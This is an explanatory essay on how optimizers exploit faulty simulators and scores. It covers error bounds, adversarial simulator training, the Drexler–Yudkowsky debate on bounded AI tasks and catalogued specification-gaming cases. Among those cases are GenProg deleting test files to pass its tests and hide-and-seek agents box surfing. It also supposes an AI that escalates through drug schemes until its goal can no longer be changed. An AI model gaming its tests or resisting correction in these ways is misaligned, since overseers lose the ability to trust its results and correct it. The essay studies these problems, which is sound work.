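H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

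With a tolerance of ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model 100 times as accurate.

The formula comes from a known limit on how far a policy's value can differ between the two models. With effective horizon h, that limit is

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

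If two policies swap rank between the models, by more than ε in each, their values must shift by more than 2ε in total. Each value can shift by at most B, so the swap is impossible if B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon.

A version of the paper's example shows that the limit cannot be improved. A robot walks along a ledge and earns a point for every step until it falls off. In reality, shuffling is safe and striding has a 1 percent chance of a fall at each step. The simulator swaps these risks, so a robot that relies on it will stride. With an effective horizon of 11, shuffling is really worth 11 points and striding 10, so the robot loses one point. With an effective horizon of 101, shuffling is worth 101 points and striding 50.5, so the same simulator error halves the robot's score.

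### Limiting time and limiting the objective

The formula does not include the number of features in the reward, so the guarantee is the same for a reward that depends on one feature as for one that depends on 50, as long as both stay between 0 and 1. Shortening the horizon improves the guarantee because errors have less time to build up. A short horizon and a narrow objective can therefore have different effects on model exploitation.

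A narrow objective can still help when the simulator is wrong only about something that never affects the score, because those errors cannot reverse a ranking. The size of the model error is a poor guide to the actual harm, as the paper's four worked examples show. Two have errors of 0.40 and 0.14 and no reversals at all, although their worst-case limits at an effective horizon of 10 are 7.83 and 5.58 points. In the other two, an error of 0.81 produces a largest reversal of 0.66 points against a limit of 8.79, while a smaller error of 0.64 produces one of 4.35 points against a limit of 8.52.

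To use the formula, a designer would have to know δ, the largest error anywhere, including in states and actions she has never considered. If the simulator is completely wrong about even one action in one state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 drops to two steps. The theorems also cover only finite numbers of states and actions, which excludes most models of physical motion unless someone first makes those models discrete.

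Training won't necessarily find a reversed pair just because one exists. An optimizer might pass over both policies and settle on one that is best in both the simulator and reality. In one of the paper's examples, a single number controls the policy, and the simulated and real scores move in opposite directions over only about the first 30 percent of its range. The theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome, which depends on where the search starts, how it moves and how long it runs.

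But a short horizon can miss benefits that arrive late, as with the bracket's tie. And because both models in the definition use the same reward, the safe horizon doesn't protect against a reward that leaves out something the designer wants.

### Training the simulator against an error-seeking policy

Another response is to leave the objective and the horizon alone and improve the simulator where an optimizer is likely to exploit it. Developers usually train a simulator to minimize its average prediction error on recorded data. A simulator can be right 99 percent of the time and still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to visit again and again. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, instead train the simulator against a policy that looks for its errors. Their goal is

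min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real environment, M̂ is the simulator and V_π is the value of policy π. The policy tries to make the two values differ as much as possible, and the simulator's training tries to shrink the largest difference.

Directly finding the policy whose value differs most between the simulator and the real environment would be hard, so the paper instead trains a policy in the real environment with a reward at each step equal to the simulator's prediction error. It proves that, if similar states have similar values, the highest total error such a policy can collect, multiplied by a constant, is an upper limit on the value difference for every policy. A large total error doesn't guarantee a large value difference, because a large prediction error may have no effect on the score. In each round of training, a second learned model, called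 a critic, estimates where the simulator is wrong, the policy gathers real data from those places, and the simulator trains on the new data.

In one demonstration, an agent had to cross a room through a narrow gap with a strong downward wind. Little of the initial data came from the gap, so the simulator predicted the wind badly. The critic picked out the gap, and later rounds collected data there. The final simulator reproduced the wind.

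Dann and colleagues then compared the method with ordinary training on five simulated control tasks. Their method lowered prediction error in the sensitive regions, such as ground contact and joint limits, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error also fell in four tasks but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 in the fifth, a pendulum. The ordinary simulators trained only on initial data that underrepresented the sensitive regions, so some of the gain may come from better data.

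A second experiment was fairer in this respect because both methods collected a million steps of data from the target environment. The comparison method gathered its data with a policy that sought reward. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each learned simulator and tested them in the target environment. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained in the comparison method's simulators failed on three. The target environments were standard physics simulations, so the experiment did not test transfer to physical robots.

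This method sends a policy into uncertain regions to collect data, whereas penalties keep it away from them. That requires access to the real environment and a willingness to let a policy seek out its least understood parts. The theoretical guarantees also fail if the data misses states that a later policy will visit. The bracket designer could do the equivalent by printing and loading the strangest designs her program proposes, adding the results to the simulator and searching again. She would probably discover the problem with edge-only contacts in the first round, when the lace fell apart, but the slender bracket would still pass the one-minute test.

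## The argument over narrow tasks for capable AI systems

The theorems above apply to optimizers with a specified search space and model. Nobody can specify these for an AI system that can plan, write software and persuade people, so the debate over giving such systems only modest tasks relies on thought experiments and general principles. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argues that limited tasks keep even very capable systems under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a system could still achieve a modest goal in terrible ways.

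### Drexler's case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with plans for the whole future of the world. He expects advanced AI to take the form of services, such as translating a text, designing a machine part or developing another AI system. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

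He is answering a worry that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2014. For a wide range of goals, a capable agent would have reason to protect itself, acquire resources and become more intelligent, since all of these would help it succeed. Drexler's argument runs as follows:

1. Any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal, so a very capable system can have a task that ends.
2. Self-protection and gathering resources pay off only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system that has to translate one sentence would waste effort on them.
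3. Practical tasks are limited in scope and duration, or people can make them so.
4. Optimizing a system for a task strips out whatever wastes effort.

He concludes that stronger optimization can make a system safer when its task is bounded. As a comparison, he points out that a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record.

A narrow subject does not make a task bounded in this sense. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. In Drexler's own example, a learning system with full access to the internet has the objective of maximizing the money that flows into certain accounts. That objective depends on a single number, but the system could pursue it by betting on a fall in share prices and then crashing a power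 grid.

Drexler relies on two kinds of protection. The first is to limit the objective in space, time and scope, so that the system isn't rewarded for remote or long-term effects. These limits give it no reason to avoid such effects, so the second is that the objective must penalize resource use and side effects. Penalizing the use of computing power also discourages elaborate schemes that nobody has foreseen, because working them out takes computing power. Developers can also withhold information, since a system can't carry out a plan that depends on facts it has no way to learn.

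Very little of this protection comes from a narrow objective, if "narrow" means scoring few features. The penalties add features to the score, and withholding information or computing power limits the search space.

Drexler's recommendation for AI advisers is an exception. Suppose an adviser has a plan that would give a client 10 points of benefit, and the client has a 50 percent chance of accepting it. If the adviser is scored on the benefit the client actually gets, an honest pitch scores 5 points on average, while a misleading pitch that raises the chance of acceptance to 90 percent scores 9. Drexler recommends scoring the plan as if the client will accept it. Both pitches then score 10, which removes the incentive to mislead the client but doesn't rule out a misleading pitch. Drexler also warns that competition may still favor advisers whose advice is appealing but harmful.

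Language models have since weakened the fourth premise. Drexler expected that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. He allowed for a translator with broad knowledge of chemistry or history, but he thought optimization would confine that knowledge to translating. Today a single model translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Developers usually adapt it to a task with instructions or further training, but it keeps its other abilities. The bounds therefore have to come from how people deploy the model, including what it can access, how long it runs and whether it remembers earlier sessions.

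### The cauldron that is never full enough

A goal can be bounded in two ways. It may depend on only a small part of the world, such as the money in one account tonight, or its score may have a maximum. Drexler means the first, a limit on which places, times and effects count. The goal "Score 1 if no star ever burns out, and 0 otherwise" has a maximum score but is not bounded in his sense, because it concerns the whole universe for all time.

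Yudkowsky tests both kinds of bound in *Task (AI goal)*, a page he wrote for Arbital, a website that covered AI alignment. In Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it carries on until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky supposes that the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. This goal concerns one cauldron and a limited period, and its score cannot exceed 1.

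The broomstick still floods the workshop if it maximizes its expected score. Its eyesight or memory might be faulty, so it can never be certain that the cauldron is full. If another bucket would raise the probability that it is full from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, the expected score rises too, and since nothing else counts, the broomstick fetches the bucket. It can always find something more to do that makes success slightly more likely.

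Drexler's costs would stop the broomstick. If each bucket subtracted 0.001 points from its score, fetching another to gain the extra 0.0009 would lower the total. But the costs would have to cover everything the broomstick could use. In Disney's story, it constructs helpers that go on pouring water, so if only its own trips were penalized, it could leave the work to them.

Yudkowsky instead suggests accepting any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. Filling the cauldron once would then be enough, and extra effort would not count as an improvement. But the rule does not exclude flooding the workshop, which also scores above 0.95, or a disaster after 1 pm. Every component of the system would also need similar limits, because a part that tried to save memory "as far as possible" would have an open-ended goal of its own.

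Yudkowsky sees advantages in limited tasks. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, he discusses an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broad abilities, that carries out a series of limited orders. The system could question its users as it worked, and it would not need to be as powerful as possible. Users might also find it easier to describe how to cure cancer safely than to describe everything of value. He estimates that this approach could reduce the problem of building a safe system from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

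Yudkowsky agrees with Drexler that limiting the search matters. In *Limited AGI*, he describes the approach as "don't run the search", rather than making sure that the search returns the right answer. He expects limiting the search to be hard, because more power would help with all sorts of tasks, and a system can often derive a particular ability from more general ones.

### Getting someone out of a burning building

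Yudkowsky's best-known argument about modest goals is in his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In its thought experiment, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in. You have an Outcome Pump, a mindless device containing a tiny time machine. The pump resets time with a probability you can set, which is higher for outcomes you don't want. If it resets 99 percent of the futures in which a coin lands heads and 1 percent of those in which it lands tails, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

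The pump can't take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and make a reset less likely the farther she is from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has a button for users who regret their wishes, and it makes futures in which somebody presses the button very unlikely. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls on you before you can press it, an outcome that also scores well.

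Suppose you forbid futures in which the building's materials scatter too widely, and your mother then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. You could forbid that too, but you also care whether she is burned or traumatized, and whether somebody else dies saving her. You would accept the family dog's death, but would rather avoid it.

Yudkowsky's argument has three premises. There are more ways to reach a goal than anyone can picture. People overlook the worst ones because they would never consider acting that way. And nobody can predict which of their values they will need to judge the route a wish-granter takes. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a wish-granter is safe only if it shares all of the wisher's standards.

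The premises support the weaker conclusion that a short wish almost always has some unacceptable solutions. Whether the pump returns one of them depends on how strongly it selects. Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters have a 10 percent chance of carrying your mother to a spot 30 meters from the center of the building within 20 minutes. An explosion has a 0.01 percent chance of throwing her 100 meters, and otherwise she stays inside.

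| What happens to her | Chance without the pump | Chance if the pump accepts any future in which she is outside | Chance if the pump strongly favors distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters carry her 30 m | 10% | 99.9% | 9% |
| An explosion throws her 100 m | 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |
| She stays inside | 89.99% | 0% | less than 0.1% |

The last column assumes that the pump keeps one in 100 futures at 100 meters, one in a million at 30 meters and one in a billion inside. Neither setting requires her to survive. With the mild setting she probably survives anyway, because rescues are much more common than explosions that throw people clear. A quantilizer works on a similar principle.

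That protection works only if a good outcome was already reasonably likely. If no firefighters could arrive in time, the mild setting would mostly produce falls and explosions. Yudkowsky means the strong setting, since he describes a pump that pushes the result about as high as it can go. He also exempts weak genies from his claim that no wish is safe, and notes that a more powerful genie could move your mother farther with a nuclear weapon.

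### The nearest plan left open

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a more general problem. When a designer penalizes one bad plan, the next-best plan may be the most similar one that avoids the penalty, as when forbidding the explosion leads to the fall from the window.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI system with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so its programmers deduct 100 points for doing so. It then considers cocaine, and after that inventing a drug that isn't on their list of penalized drugs. The programmers add a penalty for giving people any psychoactive drug by force. The system considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying humans to do it, and then running advertisements so that people will take it voluntarily.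 After another penalty, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, the programmers can no longer change its goal.

Each penalty removes plans, consistent with the rule that adding a requirement never enlarges the set of solutions. But more plans become available as the system grows more capable, so a patch that covers every bad plan available today may miss one that becomes available next month.

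Yudkowsky gives three conditions for the problem:

- **The search selects plans by their results.** If heroin serves the goal, a similar drug probably does too.
- **The range of plans is too rich for anyone to check.** In tic-tac-toe, a designer could forbid the center square and confirm that no other square is equivalent to it.
- **Nobody has defined exactly what is good.** Chess is also too rich to check move by move, but a program can identify checkmate precisely, so its designers don't need endless patches.

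He recommends allowing only plans in approved categories, instead of allowing everything except a list of forbidden ones. The rule limiting the bracket program to L shapes was of this kind.

A commenter named Paul replied that a system that maximizes some quantity minus improvised penalties "looks totally doomed". He thought that most reasonable developers would therefore try other designs. AI researchers who dismiss the problem may do so because they do not expect advanced systems to pursue an explicit goal. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives, once worked out in detail, would also search a rich set of plans for the best one. Both accepted that the problem follows from the three conditions, but they disagreed about whether future systems would meet them.

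### Constraints learned from people

Anyone who has read about fires knows how rescuers work and that they don't blow up buildings. Today's language models have the same information because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A system's *prior* means its tendencies before anyone gives it a particular objective. If its prior comes from human behavior, the system will mostly propose human-like plans, which already respect many constraints that the objective leaves out. According to this argument, a short instruction can be safe because it selects from a set of mostly sensible plans.

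Drexler made a version of this argument before language models were in wide use. He proposed training models on news, history, fiction, law and philosophy to predict what people would approve or disapprove of. Volunteers would try to fool the models to expose their mistakes. A design service could use the predictions to include features that people normally want and to drop options with foreseeable bad effects. If the models predicted that people would be concerned, but it was unclear whether they would approve, the service could ask them.

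The shelf brackets show that it matters whether the prior guides the search or is applied only to its results. A program that imitated human designers would almost never propose the lace, since people don't make brackets like that. A program that searched freely and then predicted approval would reject the lace only if it knew that the bracket would crumble, and the faulty simulator indicates that it won't. Drexler acknowledges that models of approval can assess the consequences that somebody predicts but may miss the rest. Imitation also has a drawback, because a program confined to common human moves would probably not have played AlphaGo's fifth-line move.

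Paul defends learned constraints in the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AGI. He starts with a system that is safe as long as it consults a human. He then replaces most of the consultations with predictions of what the human would say, and keeps a small random share of real ones. If the predictions are accurate, the new system can fail catastrophically only where the original would have failed. He thinks this is necessary because involving people in every longer-term decision would soon become impractical.

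Paul expects that most prediction errors would be harmless. A system that sometimes misjudged his wishes would do things he didn't quite want, but it would be unlikely to predict that he would give an order that leads to his death. Avoiding that error doesn't require a complete theory of human values. He also thinks a trained classifier could recognize most instructions that a person would strongly object to.

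Yudkowsky's first objection is that predicting human judgment may be harder than it looks. He would rather ask a cautious system for a burrito, have it avoid unnecessary side effects, and check any large effects it expects. That system would not need to predict what people think about the long-term impact of AI burrito-making on society. Paul doubts that this is easier, because he sees little hope of defining harm without predicting what people would call harmful.

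Yudkowsky's other objection applies even if every prediction is accurate. A system that searches for plans people would approve could find one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object is a small example of the same problem. Paul's guarantee doesn't cover this because it assumes that the original system was safe, an assumption Yudkowsky sees as most of the problem.

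The strength of the search makes a large difference too. Suppose a classifier misses one in 10,000 objectionable plans. If a system produces 100 objectionable plans while imitating people, the chance that any of them gets through is about 1 percent. If a search generates a million objectionable plans, about 100 get through, and the search may well select one of those if it scores highly. Paul accepts that something may go wrong if a system optimizes its plans to get past the classifier, but he thinks developers should never let a system do that.

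Knowing what people want is also different from acting on it. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky denied ever arguing that a superintelligent system would struggle to predict human values. He wrote that the essay concerns how much a designer has to build into such a system's goals. A system could predict that you would hate the explosion and still choose it, if its choice didn't depend on that prediction.

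Language models plan using what they learned from people, so the separation is less complete for them than in the essay. But human writing also includes fraud, sabotage and fictional villains. With a suitable prompt, a language model can play a character who wants to conquer the world as readily as one who wants to help with a tax return. Further training that rewards high scores can also move a model away from human habits, which then offer less protection.

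### What remains in dispute

Drexler and Yudkowsky agree on more of the logic than their conclusions suggest. Drexler accepts that a narrow goal can have terrible solutions, as his power grid example shows, and Yudkowsky accepts that a task could have a natural stopping point. Yudkowsky's strongest claim, that no wish is safe without a complete human morality, follows from his premises only if the search is powerful and free to use almost any means.

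Drexler's argument depends on how people will build and use AI. He argues that nobody needs to give one AI system a task as broad as curing cancer, which some worry might lead it to steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Separate systems could model cells, run experiments in particular laboratories and write up the results, while people supervised spending and clinical trials. A developer could follow this plan, but could also decide that a single agent with wide access is quicker or cheaper. Drexler regards unsafe development as a danger from bad actors, provided that safety doesn't slow the work down much. If it does, responsible companies would also be tempted to develop AI unsafely.

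The argument from learned priors depends on what AI systems do when a human-like plan scores lower than an exploit. If they nearly always chose the human-like plan, that would support Paul's optimism, at least for searches as strong as those tested. If they chose exploits more often when given more attempts or more training on the score, that would support Yudkowsky's concern. Researchers can count these choices in controlled tests of today's AI agents, but the results may not carry over to systems that search much harder.

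## Collected reports of simulated physics being exploited

Researchers have seen much simpler optimizers return exploits since at least 1994, but for a long time they mostly discussed these exploits in the lab or at conferences. Lehman and colleagues wanted a written record, so they wrote to digital evolution mailing lists to ask for first-hand accounts of surprising results. Digital evolution is the use of optimizers that imitate natural selection. They received 90 accounts and published 32, first as a preprint in 2018 and then in a journal in 2020. Everyone who contributed a published account became a co-author.

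They sorted the stories into four groups:

- **Misspecified fitness functions.** A fitness function is this field's name for the objective. In these stories it rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted.
- **Unintended debugging.** The search exploited a bug that the researchers did not know about.
- **Exceeded expectations.** The solution was valid, and better or stranger than anyone had thought possible. This group includes a circuit evolved on a physical chip.
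- **Convergence with biology.** The results resembled living things, such as programs that became parasites of other programs.

The third group consists of inventions. In one story, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after it broke a leg, so they used a simulation to search for the fastest gait for each combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot could not walk if its feet never touched the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

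### When the score was wrong

Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 are among the best-known products of digital evolution. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that turned its joints, and Sims evolved the two together. For movement on land, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike wriggling, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep moving.

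A tall creature could score for speed by falling over, even in an accurate simulator. If a tower 10 m tall topples about its foot, its middle moves 5 m sideways, which averages 0.5 m per second over a ten-second test, even if none of its joints work. Sims changed the test to give each creature time to settle before scoring began, by which point a tower would already have fallen.

In 2008, Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the search returned a tall tower that stood still, since its center of gravity was already high. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. When he watched those creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin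 pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Once the new score ruled out the motionless tower, the search found a tower that tipped over, much as Yudkowsky's account of the nearest unblocked strategy would predict.

Sometimes an exploit is obvious as soon as an expert looks at it. An earlier study had used a different kind of algorithm to design a lens system and identified two families of designs as probably the best. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a design that outperformed them by a factor of two. It met all the formal requirements, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. Lehman and colleagues attribute such cases to knowledge that experts take for granted and so never write into the score. They also describe a search that used the echoes of controlled explosions to infer the arrangement of rocks underground.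 Its result scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept it.

### When a candidate changes the test

GenProg repairs programs by evolving patches, and it scores each patch by the number of tests the patched program passes. When MIT Lincoln Lab tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order.

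In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. The researchers read the programs and found they were still broken. One program had deleted the text files, and the test gave full marks when those files were missing, so the other programs passed as well.

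The sorting test needed another requirement, for example that the output contain all the original numbers, while the file comparison needed a smaller search space in which candidates could not delete the files.

Limiting one resource can also fail to prevent the unwanted behavior. Researchers on a third project limited how much processor time each program could use, to stop programs from running endlessly. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used almost no processor time. In all three projects, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain actions.

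### When the physics was wrong

Sims met a different kind of fault when he tried to evolve swimming. A physics simulator moves everything forward in short time steps. Sims's first version used the Euler method, which in its simplest form treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. That works well for slow motion but adds energy when something moves back and forth quickly. For a part that swings on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

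1 + (2πfΔt)²,

where f is the number of swings per second and Δt is the length of a step in seconds. Suppose a step lasts a thousandth of a second. A part that swings once a second gains about 4 percent in energy each second, which a researcher might never notice. A part that swings ten times a second has about 51 times as much energy after one second as it had at the start.

Sims's creatures exploited errors of this kind by rapidly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he tried to evolve jumping, the search found a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

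Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem in 2013 with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it estimated would be more stable. The search produced robots with only a few cells. The longer the step, the further the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

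A robot's size therefore determined how accurately the simulator tested it. The search favored the candidates the model was most wrong about, as with the oddly shaped brackets in the discussion of the optimizer's curse. Cheney's team increased the damping where robots touched the ground, changed how the simulator calculated the time step, and raised the minimum size of a robot. Raising the minimum size limits the search space, but none of the three changes affected what the score rewarded.

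A simulator error can also give the best scores to some of the worst solutions. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. Controllers scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Some controllers created forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as a four-digit mechanical counter goes from 9999 to 0000. The simulator then calculated the score as if there were no force, so these controllers got perfect scores.

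Repairing a simulator one fault at a time doesn't always succeed. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-tested model of the forces between atoms to score each arrangement. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a case of a misspecified fitness function, but it is also a case of faulty simulated physics, because the energy model provided the score.

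### Hide-and-seek

Exploits of this kind also occur in reinforcement learning, not only in digital evolution. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used it to train agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost a point when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. An agent that went too far outside an 18-meter square lost 10 points. The agents received no reward for using the boxes or ramps.

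After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. The simulator let an agent propel itself whether or not it was standing on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it took the box along.

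The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built a shelter. This blocked the exploit without any change to the physics, but teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything.

Box surfing was possible from the first game, since the rule for movement did not change, but the researchers would have seen no sign of it if they had stopped after 200 million games. The amount of data behind each policy update also mattered. The standard setting was 64,000 short stretches of play. With 8,000 or 16,000, according to OpenAI, the agents never even learned to lock the ramps away in the time allowed. The reward and the physics were the same in those runs, so a weaker search that finds no exploits is poor evidence that a simulator has no exploitable faults.

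*Specification Gaming Examples*, the public list that Krakovna maintains, includes three other exploits from the same project. Hiders used faults in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena. Seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders also occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly, which required no error in the physics, until the researchers added a penalty to the score for leaving the arena.

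### The public list

A copy of the list saved in April 2024 has 62 entries, hardly more than in 2020, and no original source in it is newer than 2021. The list credits 14 of its entries to the Lehman collection, so adding the two totals together would count some cases twice. The other entries extend the range of tasks, as these five examples show:

| Task | What the designer rewarded | What the program did | Fault |
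|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot makes pancakes | Time the pancake spends off the ground | Threw the pancake as high as it could | Score |
| Simulated four-legged robot carries a ball on its back | Moving without dropping the ball | Let the ball fall into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor | Score |
| Real robot vacuum cleaner learns to navigate | Speed, with a penalty for hitting the bumper sensors | Drove backwards, because it had no bumpers at the rear | Score |
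| Simulated creature sticks to a ceiling | Average height | Used a bug to jump outside the simulated space | Physics |
| Simulated "half-cheetah" runs | Forward speed | Caused a numerical overflow | Physics |

The vacuum cleaner operated in a real room, so it had no simulated physics to exploit.

### What the reports can and cannot establish

These cases are strong evidence that a very simple objective doesn't prevent exploits. Speed, height and energy are about as simple as scores get, and the exploits came from different algorithms, simulators and research groups. Long use by people doesn't guarantee that a system has no exploitable bugs either. In the arcade game Q\*bert, an evolutionary algorithm found a bug that raised the best score by an AI program from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of the original game, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug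 even after decades of play.

Many of the faults seem obvious once explained. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was. The stories are also the researchers' own accounts of what surprised them, although the organizers checked the facts with them.

The collections can't show how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues asked specifically for surprises and then chose what they call a "greatest hits" selection, which makes exploits look more common than they are. But many exploits never reach print, because researchers fix the bug and publish only the experiment that finally worked, and this makes exploits look rarer. If the 90 submissions came from 1,000 projects, 9 percent of projects produced a story worth sending, but the figure falls to 0.09 percent if they came from 100,000.

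Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and they suggest a survey to measure how often researchers experience it. OpenAI similarly writes in its account of hide-and-seek that agents "quite often" exploit an environment in unintended ways. The people who build these systems are well placed to judge, but neither group gives a rate.

The reports also can't show whether narrow objectives lead to more exploits than broad ones. Most of the scores in these reports depend on one or two features, but simple scores are normal in digital evolution, so they would make up most of a collection like this even if broader scores led to exploits just as often. A fair comparison would run the same search in the same simulator with a narrow score and with a broader one. Krcah ran two scores for the same task, but each measured only a single height.

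## Experiments with circuits evolved on real hardware

A search can't exploit faults in simulated physics if it tests every candidate in the physical world. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex did this with electronic circuits. A program set up each candidate circuit on real hardware, measured its output and bred new candidates from the best ones. Researchers call this method intrinsic hardware evolution.

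### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) describes the best-known of these experiments. Adrian Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of identical cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. Each cell performs a simple logical operation, such as AND, on signals from its four neighbors, and can also pass signals straight through. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, where 1,800 bits controlled what the cells did and how they connected. That allows 2^1,800 circuits, a number with 542 digits. No setting could damage the chip, so he didn't have to forbid any.

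The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could time the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, and each cycle of the input lasts at least tens of thousands of times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

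Each generation had 50 circuits. To score one, the program loaded it onto the chip and fed in five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while a separate device measured the output voltage. Apart from scaling, the score was

| average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz |.

The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 places went to mutated offspring, most of which combined bits from two parents. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

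Under this score, a circuit that just copies its input should get zero, since a square wave is high half the time at any frequency. But the measuring device read about 0.7 percent higher for a copied 1 kHz wave than for a copied 10 kHz wave, and the search got stuck on these circuits. Thompson fixed this by calibrating the two averages separately.

The best circuit changed as follows:

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
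|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high at 1 kHz, still roughly a copy at 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high at 1 kHz and mostly low at 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low at 1 kHz, high with rapid glitches at 10 kHz |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible change up to generation 5,000 |

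Between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the tone that produced the high output switched. The switch did not lower the circuit's score, because the score depended on the size of the difference between the outputs for the two tones, regardless of its sign.

Thompson writes that some of the intermediate waveforms would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic cell is a small group of transistors that amplifies voltages. Designers follow strict timing rules so that each cell settles at 0 or 1 before its inputs change, which lets them ignore how it behaves before it settles. Thompson's search did not impose these rules, so the circuits it evolved could also use that behavior.

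### Cells with no wire to the output

To find out which cells contributed to the circuit's behavior, Thompson first traced every wired path that led to the output. About half of the cells and wires were on such a path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the score again. If the score did not drop, the program left the clamp in place and tried another cell. Some clamps had effects that were too small for the program to detect but that added up, so for those cells Thompson watched the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

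At the end, 32 cells remained that he could not clamp without harming performance. Some of them had no wired path to the output. Clamping one of these cells in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Clamping the one farthest to the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though that cell's own output was not connected to anything. Two working connections did pass through it.

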